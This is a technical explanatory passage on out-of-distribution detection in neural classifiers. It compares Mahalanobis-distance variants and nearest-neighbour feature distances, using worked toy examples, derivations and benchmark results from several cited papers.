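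## Mahalanobis distance to a class, to the whole training set, and the difference between them

Showing someone an input's nearest training examples, or measuring the distance to them, requires storing training examples. Mahalanobis distance takes less storage because it needs only the mean of each class's features and a description of how the features vary around that mean, which is used to scale the distance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) needed just 2 to 6 megabytes per data set for image models with 512 to 768 features.

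We can measure the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the mean of each class or to the mean of the whole training set, or subtract one distance from the other. These three scores use the class labels differently, and the best one depends on the kind of OOD input.

### One mean per class and one shared covariance

The class version for deep networks comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let $h_i$ be the features of training example $i$ at the last layer before the output, $N$ the number of training examples and $N_c$ the number in class $c$. The method computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix $S$, which records how the features vary around their class means, averaged over all classes:

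$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

For a new input with features $h$, the class distance is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

$$M_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_c M_c(x), \qquad M_c(x) = (h-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

This is a squared distance, but we call it a distance, as the papers on this method do. In the earlier example on a line (A at 0 and 1, B at 4 and 5), the class means are 0.5 and 4.5. Every training point is 0.5 from its class mean, so $S$ is 0.25.

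| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 54.76 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.5 | 144 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,521 | 961 | 961 |

The class distance at 3.5 is 4, whether the classifier predicts A or B. Like other scores that minimise over classes, it does not depend on the prediction. The labels still affect it, because they determine the means and $S$.

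Lee and colleagues chose this distance because of its connection with the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the log density of class $c$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}M_c(x)$ plus a constant. Multiplying out $M_c$ gives a term $h^\top S^{-1} h$, which is the same for every class and cancels when we turn the densities into class probabilities. The remaining expression is linear in $h$, so the probabilities have the form of a softmax output layer.

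The cancelled term measures how extreme the features are overall. At 20 on the line, the two distances differ by 560, so the probability of class B is almost 100%. But the distance to B is 961, so B is also a very poor fit.

The argument does not work in reverse, because a network can have a softmax output without Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

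They then tested how well the score separates house numbers (SVHN) from the ordinary test images of a CIFAR-10 network.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 86.55% |
| Class distance | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| Class distance with altered inputs | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| Class distance at all layers | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| Class distance with both additions | 99.14% | 96.42% |

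*The last column uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.*

ODIN refines softmax confidence by dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering each image to raise the network's confidence. Lee and colleagues' first addition also alters each image slightly, but to reduce its class distance. Their second computes the distance at every layer and takes a weighted sum. Without these additions, the class distance beat softmax confidence but not ODIN, so the headline result of 99.14% depends heavily on them.

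The layer weights come from a small classifier trained on validation examples. If those examples include OOD images from the collection used in the test, the result may not carry over to other collections.

### One Gaussian for the whole training set

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) doubted the Gaussian explanation. A softmax layer computes each logit from an inner product between the features and a weight vector, so it separates classes largely by direction. The features of each class therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin in a different direction, which gives the classes different covariances.

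To find out what made the score work, they removed the labels. Their "marginal" version uses a single mean $\mu_0$ and a single covariance $T$ for the whole training set:

$$M_0(x) = (h-\mu_0)^\top T^{-1} (h-\mu_0), \qquad T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\mu_0)(h_i-\mu_0)^\top.$$

We call this the whole-set distance. Unlike the training-set distance, it can be small where no training points are nearby. On the line, it is zero at 2.5, the overall mean, which lies in the gap between the classes.

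Despite this weakness, the whole-set distance had the same AUROC as the class distance on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 93.92%, so using the class labels gave no measurable benefit on this test.

Kamoi and Kobayashi next asked which directions in feature space were responsible. They used principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered from the one in which the features vary most to the one in which they vary least. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$ and $a_j$ is how far the input lies from the mean in that direction, then

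$$M = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to unusual values in directions where the training data hardly vary. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the distance if the variance in that direction is 0.01, but only 0.01 if the variance is 100. A partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only some of the components.

| Components used | Class distance | Whole-set distance |
|---|---|---|
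| All 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09% | – |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05% | 93.94% |

*AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.*

Leaving out the nine directions with the most variation did no harm. Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained simple classifiers on the components of the whole-set version. With all 512 components or just the first nine, accuracy was 94.1%. With components 10 to 512 it was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The same components that detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.94% therefore held little information about the classes. (The components behind the 94.05% are slightly different directions, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means before computing them.)

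They say they chose nine arbitrarily, but nine is enough because the means of ten classes can differ from the overall mean in at most nine independent directions, just as three points always lie in a plane.

The whole-set distance also did well in a larger comparison that altered the inputs and used all layers. Across 18 pairings of network and OOD data set, its AUROC was never more than 0.8 percentage points below the class distance's. However, both detectors were trained on examples from the same OOD collection as the test images.

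Neither distance is generally more robust when the detectors are trained on one OOD collection and tested on another. For one CIFAR-100 network, with detectors trained on house numbers and tested on small ImageNet pictures, the AUROC of the class distance fell from 98.2% to 58.4%, while the whole-set distance still reached 85.1%. For one CIFAR-10 network in the same kind of test, the class distance did better, with 96.5% against 92.9%.

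Labels mattered more for some adversarial images. The DeepFool attack looks for a very small change to an image that alters the prediction. On a CIFAR-100 network, the class distance detected DeepFool images with an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 73.5% for the whole-set distance. This may be because such images end up between two classes, where the whole-set distance can be small, as at 2.5 on the line. But the gap was only 0.4 percentage points for the corresponding CIFAR-10 network.

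Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the whole-set distance and softmax confidence rely on different information, so they combined the distance with ODIN, which uses softmax confidence. In detecting house-number images given to a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN alone scored 95.5%, the distance alone 97.7% and the combination 99.4%. Combining them also improved detection for most other dataset pairings.

### Subtracting the whole-set distance

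House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) studied harder cases, such as telling CIFAR-10 photographs from the CIFAR-100 photographs used to train a network. Both sets show everyday objects and animals, but their classes differ. On this task, the whole-set distance had an AUROC of 52.88%, barely better than chance. The class distance reached 74.91%, so using class labels added 22 percentage points.

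Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the whole-set distance from the class distance:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - M_0(x).$$

The difference is high when the input fits every class much worse than it fits the training data as a whole. In the Gaussian model, it is, up to constants, the logarithm of the ratio of the whole training set's density to the best-fitting class's density. The table gives its values on the line, where $T$ is 4.25.

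| Input | Class distance | Whole-set distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 3.76 |
| 6.5 | 16 | 3.76 | 12.24 |
| 20 | 961 | 72.06 | 888.94 |

The inputs at 2.5, 6.5 and 20 still count as unusual by relative distance, because each has a class distance much larger than its whole-set distance.

Ren and colleagues compared the scores on networks they had trained from scratch. In the genomics task, the classifier learned to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences of 250 letters, and the OOD sequences came from 60 other classes.

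| Trained on | OOD inputs | Softmax confidence | Class distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.14% | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.27% | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 66.53% | 53.10% | 68.98% |

The subtraction raised AUROC on all three tasks, by up to 15.9 percentage points. Much of this gain made up for a weakness of the class distance, which alone had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on every task. The relative distance exceeded softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

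Splitting the distance into components showed the source of that weakness. In the CIFAR-100 network, the CIFAR-10 photographs had larger distances than ordinary images along the 120 directions with the most variation. The two groups had similar distances along the remaining directions, which were so numerous that they made up a large part of the total. Using only the top directions helped, but the best cutoff, 76 directions, gave 79.72%, and users would have to find that cutoff for each network, whereas the relative distance needs no tuning.

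In the genomics network, the class distance also performed worse as the classifier improved. Its AUROC was 66.19% early in training, when test accuracy was 82.2%, and fell to 53.10% by the time accuracy reached 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Ren and colleagues also measured both distances in large networks first trained on other data, before and after fine-tuning (further training on the classes of the task). ViT is an image network, BERT is a text network, and CLINC is a dataset of user requests sorted by what the user wants.

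| Network and task | Before: class | Before: relative | After: class | After: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% |
| BERT, CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% |
| BERT, bacterial DNA | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% |

Before fine-tuning, the relative distance performed much better on all four tasks. Afterwards, it performed slightly worse on three, but still much better on the genomics task. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not help distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

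### Why the two sets of results agree

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that directions with little information about the classes detect OOD inputs very well, whereas Ren and colleagues improved detection by reducing the influence of such directions. We show with a short derivation of our own that these findings are compatible. Ren and colleagues make a similar point with a simulation.

A training point's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its class mean plus the class mean's deviation from the overall mean. Averaging over the training set therefore splits the whole-set covariance into two parts:

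$$T = S + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top.$$

$B$ is the covariance of the class means. On the line, it is 4, and $4.25 = 0.25 + 4$.

Now shift an input's features by a vector $v$. The distances change by

$$\Delta M_c = v^\top S^{-1} v + 2\,v^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

$$\Delta M_0 = v^\top T^{-1} v + 2\,v^\top T^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

Suppose that $B S^{-1} v = 0$. Then $T S^{-1} v = (S+B)\,S^{-1} v = v$, so $T^{-1}v = S^{-1}v$ and the first terms of the two changes are equal. The second terms then differ by $2\,v^\top S^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_0)$. To see that this is zero, multiply $B S^{-1}v = 0$ on the left by $v^\top S^{-1}$:

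$$\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\big(v^\top S^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_0)\big)^2 = 0.$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The shift therefore changes the distances to every class and to the whole training set by the same amount. The nearest class and the relative distance stay the same, however large the shift.

If the features vary independently within a class, these are shifts in directions where all the class means coincide. For example, suppose every point on the line also has a second coordinate, independent of the first, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. An input at 0.8 with a second coordinate of 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean in that coordinate. This adds 100 to both distances, so the class distance is 100.36 and the whole-set distance is 100.68. The relative distance is still −0.32, the same as if the second coordinate were 0, so by that measure the input looks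 like an ordinary member of A.

Such directions can also obscure a real difference between ordinary and OOD inputs. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the inputs have 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first coordinate, the two classes have means of −1 and 1, and the OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 coordinates have the same distribution for all inputs. Each OOD mean is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to an OOD input's class distance on average. The other coordinates add about 1,023 to every input's distance, but this amount varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 45. The variation obscures much of the difference of 64, and the class distance has an AUROC of 83.13%. Subtracting the whole-set distance cancels the contribution of the 1,023 coordinates. The average relative distance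 is then about 0 for ordinary inputs and 56 for OOD inputs, and AUROC rises to 100%.

Whether the subtraction helps therefore depends on the directions in which the OOD inputs differ from the training data. Directions in which the classes share a mean help detect far-OOD inputs but hinder the detection of near-OOD inputs. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in these directions, so both the class distance and the whole-set distance detect them. CIFAR-10 photographs vary much like CIFAR-100 photographs in these directions, which then add only noise.

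With $C$ classes, the class means differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions, so a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features has at least 503 directions in which a shift leaves the relative distance unchanged. For CIFAR-100, the limit is 99 directions, which roughly matches the 120 in which Ren and colleagues could tell the OOD photographs apart.

The variance along a direction is separate from whether the class means differ there. *ReMaD* illustrates this by improving the class distance when it leaves out directions with very little variation within classes. Bolluyt and Comaniciu used three networks trained to match images with captions, without fine-tuning them, and kept the directions that account for 95% or 99% of the variance within classes. AUROC was higher than with the full class distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. On ImageNet, it rose by 4.9 to 7.8 percentage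 points for far-OOD images but only 1.7 to 3.1 for near-OOD images.

This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions help detect far-OOD images. But Bolluyt and Comaniciu removed only the last 1% to 5% of the variance, while Kamoi and Kobayashi's first nine components left out about 30%, so the useful directions may lie in between. If the variance along a direction is only 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the distance, so small irregularities in unused features can outweigh everything else. The networks also differ, since Kamoi and Kobayashi's had been trained on the classes in question.

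### Mahalanobis++: removing the length of the feature vector

The class distance works very well for some ImageNet networks and badly for others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution with around a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length. In the networks where the class distance did badly, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

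Short vectors then get small distances whatever they represent. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and the covariance is the identity matrix, so that Mahalanobis distance is squared Euclidean distance. An ordinary image with features (25, 0) points in the same direction as the class mean but has a class distance of 225. An OOD image with features (0, 2) is perpendicular to the mean, yet its distance is only 104. Müller and Hein saw the same pattern in real networks. Detection improved when they lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations and short vectors, so the class distance often fails to flag them.

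Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. In the example, the ordinary image then has a distance of 0 and the OOD image a distance of 2.

Normalising also addresses Kamoi and Kobayashi's objection about spokes, because it removes the outward spread of each class. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared variance. Normalising reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2 network. The class distance already worked well on a ViT trained with a particular recipe, and its deviation was 0.05 both before and after normalising.

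They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD data sets and measured the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better. Normalising reduced the average from 42.5% to 34.9% for the class distance, and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative distance. The best method not based on Mahalanobis distance averaged 41.9%. For the class distance, one network had an unusually large improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the other 43 improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

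Normalising made the class distance worse for three networks. Two were ViTs trained with the recipe just mentioned, and their vector lengths already behaved as the Gaussian model predicts. The third was a ResNet-50.

The improvement was larger on artificial images. The tests used 17 kinds of noise and other simple patterns, and a method failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain class distance failed 5, 10 or 14 tests, depending on the network, while the normalised distance failed none. On CIFAR-100, normalisation reduced the average share of OOD images accepted across eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

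Müller and Hein's results for three networks are also a rough check of the derivation. If the relative distance removes noise that matters for near-OOD images but also discards a signal that matters for far-OOD images, it should help more with near-OOD images.

| OOD data set | Class | Relative | Class, normalised | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 47.0% | 41.2% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
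| SSB-hard (near) | 69.3% | 66.1% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 18.0% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Textures (far) | 39.6% | 39.7% | 32.4% | 37.1% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 3.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

*Share of OOD images accepted, averaged over ConvNeXtV2-B, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B.*

Without normalisation, subtracting the whole-set distance improved detection by 5.8 and 3.2 percentage points on the near-OOD sets but made little difference on the far-OOD sets. With normalisation, the subtraction worsened detection on every set, most clearly on Textures and OpenImage-O. Variation in length may have been a large part of the noise that the subtraction removed. The pattern fits the derivation, but three networks are a small sample, and they differed considerably.

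The ResNet-50 result also fits this pattern. The model has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so there are at least 1,049 directions in which a shift does not change the relative distance. Subtracting the whole-set distance raised the share of OOD images accepted from 49.5% to 62.5%.

As with DuFP, normalising discards any signal in the vector's length and limits how large the distance can get. Müller and Hein's results suggest that using the length does more harm than good for most networks.

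The normalisation itself uses no labels. They enter Mahalanobis++ where they enter the original class distance, through the class means and the shared covariance.

### MahaVar: how much the class distances differ

The class distance keeps only the smallest of the distances to the class means. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found useful information in the others. When they sorted an input's distances to all the classes, an ordinary image typically had one small distance and many large ones of similar size. OOD images had a less pronounced minimum. The distances of an ordinary image therefore vary more from class to class, and MahaVar subtracts a multiple of this variance from the normalised class distance:

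$$M_{\text{var}}(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[M_c(x)\big].$$

High values indicate an OOD input. If there are ten classes and an ordinary image has a distance of 0 to its own class and 2 to each of the other nine, the variance of its distances is 0.36. An OOD image with a distance of 2 to all ten has a variance of 0.

To explain the pattern, Kim and Yoon use an idealised picture of a trained network, in which the features of each class lie close to the class mean and all the means are equally far apart. If an ordinary input lies exactly at its class mean, and the squared Euclidean distance between any two of the $C$ means is $K^2$, the variance is

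$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

With $C = 10$ and $K^2 = 2$, this gives the 0.36 in the example. Kim and Yoon prove that ordinary inputs have a higher variance than an OOD input if the features of the OOD input are close enough to a right angle with every class mean. This condition is strict, since with 1,000 classes the angles must all be within about 1.8 degrees of a right angle, even if ordinary features sit exactly on their class means. Another result drops the condition but assumes that ordinary inputs deviate from their class mean only in directions that the class means span, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealised limit. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

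| Trained on | Class distance | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12% | 90.80% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 82.75% | 83.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.24% | 87.75% | 88.64% |

*AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data sets. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks.*

The variance term added 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points to Mahalanobis++, much less than normalisation had added to the plain class distance. On ImageNet, AUROC rose on four of the five OOD data sets, including both near-OOD sets, and was practically unchanged on Textures.

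Variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.91% on ImageNet. The example on the line suggests that this is because, without normalisation, variance can make a distant input look far more ordinary than one among the training points. The variance of two numbers is the square of half their difference, which is 740 at 0.8 and 78,400 at 20. Normalised features cannot move outward like this. Even without normalisation, though, adding the variance term improved the ImageNet result from 80.24% to 86.76%.

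Another drawback is that the weight $\alpha$ must be tuned. Kim and Yoon chose it separately for each ImageNet network, using a validation set of pictures from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 for a ResNet-50 lowered AUROC on the validation set from 92.75% to 89.30%. A version based on a ratio doesn't need this weight and did about as well on that network, with 88.40% against 88.24%.

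The idealised picture also suggests that the variance term will help when the feature space has at least 999 dimensions, the fewest in which a thousand means can be equally far apart. AUROC rose by about 1.2 percentage points for the two networks with 2,048 and 1,024 features, but by only 0.3 for a ViT with 768. These are only three networks, though, and other differences between them could also explain the gap.

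MahaVar uses the labels more than Mahalanobis++ does, because it compares the nearest class with all the others. In this respect it resembles the trust score, but it treats all classes alike and never uses the classifier's prediction. At 3.5 on the line, the distances are 36 and 4 and their variance is 256, whichever class the classifier predicts.

A detector could use the prediction by replacing the smallest distance with $M_{\hat y(x)}$, the distance to the mean of the predicted class. At 3.5 this would raise the score from 4 to 36. The score would change only when the nearest mean belongs to a class other than the predicted one. If the classifier and the nearest-mean rule are each right on 94% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 12% of them. At least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so the change would matter most for finding errors, but none of these papers tests its distances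 on that task.

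## Nearest-neighbour distance in learned features, with and without class labels

Mahalanobis distance works best when each class is roughly Gaussian, whereas the distance to stored training examples does not depend on the shape of a class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether each class's features in a trained network were Gaussian and found that they were not. They therefore used the distance to the k-th nearest training point to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

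### The detector

A program runs the training set through the network once and stores every example's last-layer features, divided by their length. For a new input with features $h$, it computes

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad r_k(x) = \|\hat h - \hat h_{(k)}\|,$$

where $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest stored vector. DkNN keeps the neighbours' labels and discards their distances, whereas this detector keeps a distance and discards the labels.

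An input counts as OOD if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs fall below. Setting this threshold requires no OOD examples. Like DkNN's calibration, the threshold limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs.

Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered the acceptance rate for OOD images by 61 percentage points on one ImageNet network. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without this step two familiar images can be far apart because both vectors are long.

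Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class, so the thousandth-nearest neighbour of an ordinary image may lie at the edge of that image's class or outside it. With a $k$ this large, the score measures how densely training data fill a wide neighbourhood, not whether one similar example exists.

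As in DuFP, the estimated density in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $1/r_k^{\,d}$, so a threshold on $r_k$ is a threshold on estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding $r_k$ matches the best possible decision based on that density estimate, assuming OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where training features are sparse.

For ImageNet, with 2,048 features per image, the stored vectors contain more than two billion numbers. Searching all of them added about 3 milliseconds per image to the network's 7 milliseconds. Searching a random 1% of the training set, with $k$ reduced to 10, gave almost the same AUROC (84.6% against 84.4%) and added no measurable time.

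### The results of 2022

The table gives the AUROC for ImageNet networks on four sets of OOD images. The energy score is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ are the logits. Unlike the softmax, it keeps the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −8 and −10, but their energy scores are 2.1 and −7.9.

| Score | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
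|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.7% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| Energy | 90.0% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance to a class | 52.7% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 85.0% | 55.5% |
| k-NN distance | 85.9% | 80.1% | 74.1% | 97.4% | 84.4% |
| k-NN distance, contrastive training | 94.9% | 88.6% | 84.7% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

With ordinary training, k-NN distance had a lower average than energy. It did accept fewer OOD images at the 95% threshold (54.7% against 58.4%), but only because of its result on Textures. On the other three sets, it accepted 69% on average, while energy accepted 60%.

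Its large lead over Mahalanobis distance may come partly from the normalisation and not only from the use of nearest neighbours, since Müller and Hein later found that the same normalisation greatly improves Mahalanobis distance on many networks.

The last row uses supervised contrastive training, which teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. Most of the paper's main results depend on this training. On CIFAR-10, k-NN distance had the highest average even with ordinary training, at 94.6% over five OOD sets compared with 93.1% for energy.

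### The same distance within a class

For $k = 1$, the smallest distance over all classes equals the training-set distance, so labels can affect the result only through the predicted class. For larger $k$, labels can matter in two ways. The table shows the distance to the second-nearest point in the earlier example on a line, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 4 and 5.

| Input | Predicted class | Without labels | Within the closest class | Within the predicted class |
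|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6.5 | B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | B | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Without labels, the inputs at 2.5 and 3.5 have the same score. Searching within one class at a time raises the score at 2.5, but the score at 3.5 rises only when it takes the predicted label into account.

In Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, the labels enter in the first way. Let $D^{(k)}(x)$ be the distance to the k-th nearest training point of any class, $D^{(k)}_c(x)$ the same distance within class $c$, and $c^*$ the class for which that distance is smallest. With $C$ classes, their score is

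$$D^{(k)}(x) + D^{(k)}_{c^*}(x) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq c^*} D^{(k)}_c(x).$$

All the distances are between vectors of logits. The first term is high for unfamiliar inputs. The other two compare the closest class with the rest, so together they are high for ambiguous inputs.

With $k = 2$, the five inputs in the table score −2.6, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 12. The inputs at 2.5 and 20 stand out, but the OOD input at 6.5 now looks more ordinary than the one at 3.5, because the last term lowers its score for being far from class A. The trust score has the same weakness at moderate distances. These five scores also do not depend on the predicted label. Replacing $c^*$ with the predicted class A would raise the score at 3.5 from −0.5 to 3.5.

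Raina and Schmah trained on at most 5,000 images, using $k = 5$ for MNIST and $k = 10$ for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for 5,000 images. The Bayesian networks average their logits over 500 sampled sets of weights.

| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary network: no labels | Ordinary network: with labels | Bayesian network: no labels | Bayesian network: with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 95.3% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
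| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 98.6% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 89.3% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 91.9% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 82.5% | 91.5% | 83.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 82.3% | 91.8% | 79.9% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 84.5% | 94.7% | 82.5% | 95.0% |

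Class labels helped in all eight CIFAR-10 comparisons. For ordinary MNIST networks, they worsened detection of Omniglot characters and NotMNIST letters by 0.5 to 7.6 percentage points at all three training-set sizes (500, 1,000 and 5,000 images). For Bayesian MNIST networks, they helped in 11 of 12 comparisons.

On CIFAR-10, the label terms raised the ordinary network's average from 81.8% to 90.3%, but the largest logit alone reached 90.7%. How much closer an input's logits are to one class than to the others is probably much the same information as how far the largest logit exceeds the others. The labels may therefore have restored information that the classifier's output already contained.

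Distance without labels can also detect unfamiliar inputs when the largest logit fails to. Raina and Schmah trained an ordinary network on 500 digits, and its largest logit was nearly always higher for Omniglot characters than for digits, which gave an AUROC of 5.6%. The k-NN distance between the same logit vectors gave an AUROC of 99.1%.

### Where the prediction enters

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested the role of the predicted label more directly in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. One of their scores measures how poorly an input can be reconstructed from a flat subspace fitted to the training features, which keeps the directions with the most variation. They compared a single subspace for the whole training set with a separate one for each class, using the predicted class's subspace to score each input.

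Using the predicted class improved this score in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on fine-tuned ViTs. Another score, CTM, compares the direction of an input's features with that of typical training features. On convolutional networks, however, projecting the features onto the predicted class's subspace before this comparison made CTM significantly worse.

Their evaluation favours scores that use the prediction, because it compares OOD inputs only with ordinary inputs that the network classified correctly. In the earlier comparison of tasks on the line, leaving out the misclassified input at 3.5 raises the predicted-class distance's AUROC for OOD detection from 75% to 100%. Leaving out misclassified inputs does no harm if the goal is to reject them along with OOD inputs, but it can overstate how well a score distinguishes OOD inputs from ordinary ones.

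A score can also use the prediction to exclude a class. One version of the score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) finds the nearest training point that the network assigns to each class, leaving out the predicted class. It averages the distances from the input to these points, then divides by the distance from the input to the mean of all the training features. Low values indicate an out-of-distribution input, on the theory that such inputs lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

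On the line, the ordinary inputs at 0.8 and 4.3 score 1.88 and 1.83, while the OOD inputs at 6.5 and 20 score 1.38 and 1.09. The misclassified input at 3.5 scores 0.5. But the denominator is almost zero near the overall mean of 2.5, so an input at 2.4 labelled A scores 16. This score makes it look like the most ordinary input, although it lies in the gap between the classes.

This version had an average AUROC of 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for k-NN distance. (The paper prints 89.2% for k-NN distance, which does not match its four individual results.) On CIFAR-100 it averaged 97.1%, against 82.9%. Its CIFAR-100 result for house numbers was 99.99%, while the best of the eight existing methods reached 84.5%. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the score is more precise with more classes because there are more boundaries. Such a large gain from such a simple score needs independent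 confirmation. The study also did not separate the effect of using labels from the effect of dividing by the distance to the mean.

In their case study, they trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it a real image of an 8, which it labelled 3. In feature space, the 8 was closer to training images of 2s than to any 3, so its predicted-class distance was greater than its training-set distance.

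### Feature collapse

Both distances are small if an unfamiliar input has familiar features, as with the letter A that a network maps next to the 4s. Researchers call this feature collapse. Suppose each input on the line also has a second coordinate, which is close to 0 throughout the training set and is unrelated to the classes. A network can classify perfectly using only the first coordinate as its feature. An input at (0.8, 100) then has the same feature as the ordinary input at (0.8, 0), so both of its distances are only 0.2.

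Nothing in ordinary training makes the network keep the second coordinate, because that coordinate does not help separate the classes. Collapse also violates the assumption behind Sun and colleagues' theorem, because it puts the OOD features in dense regions.

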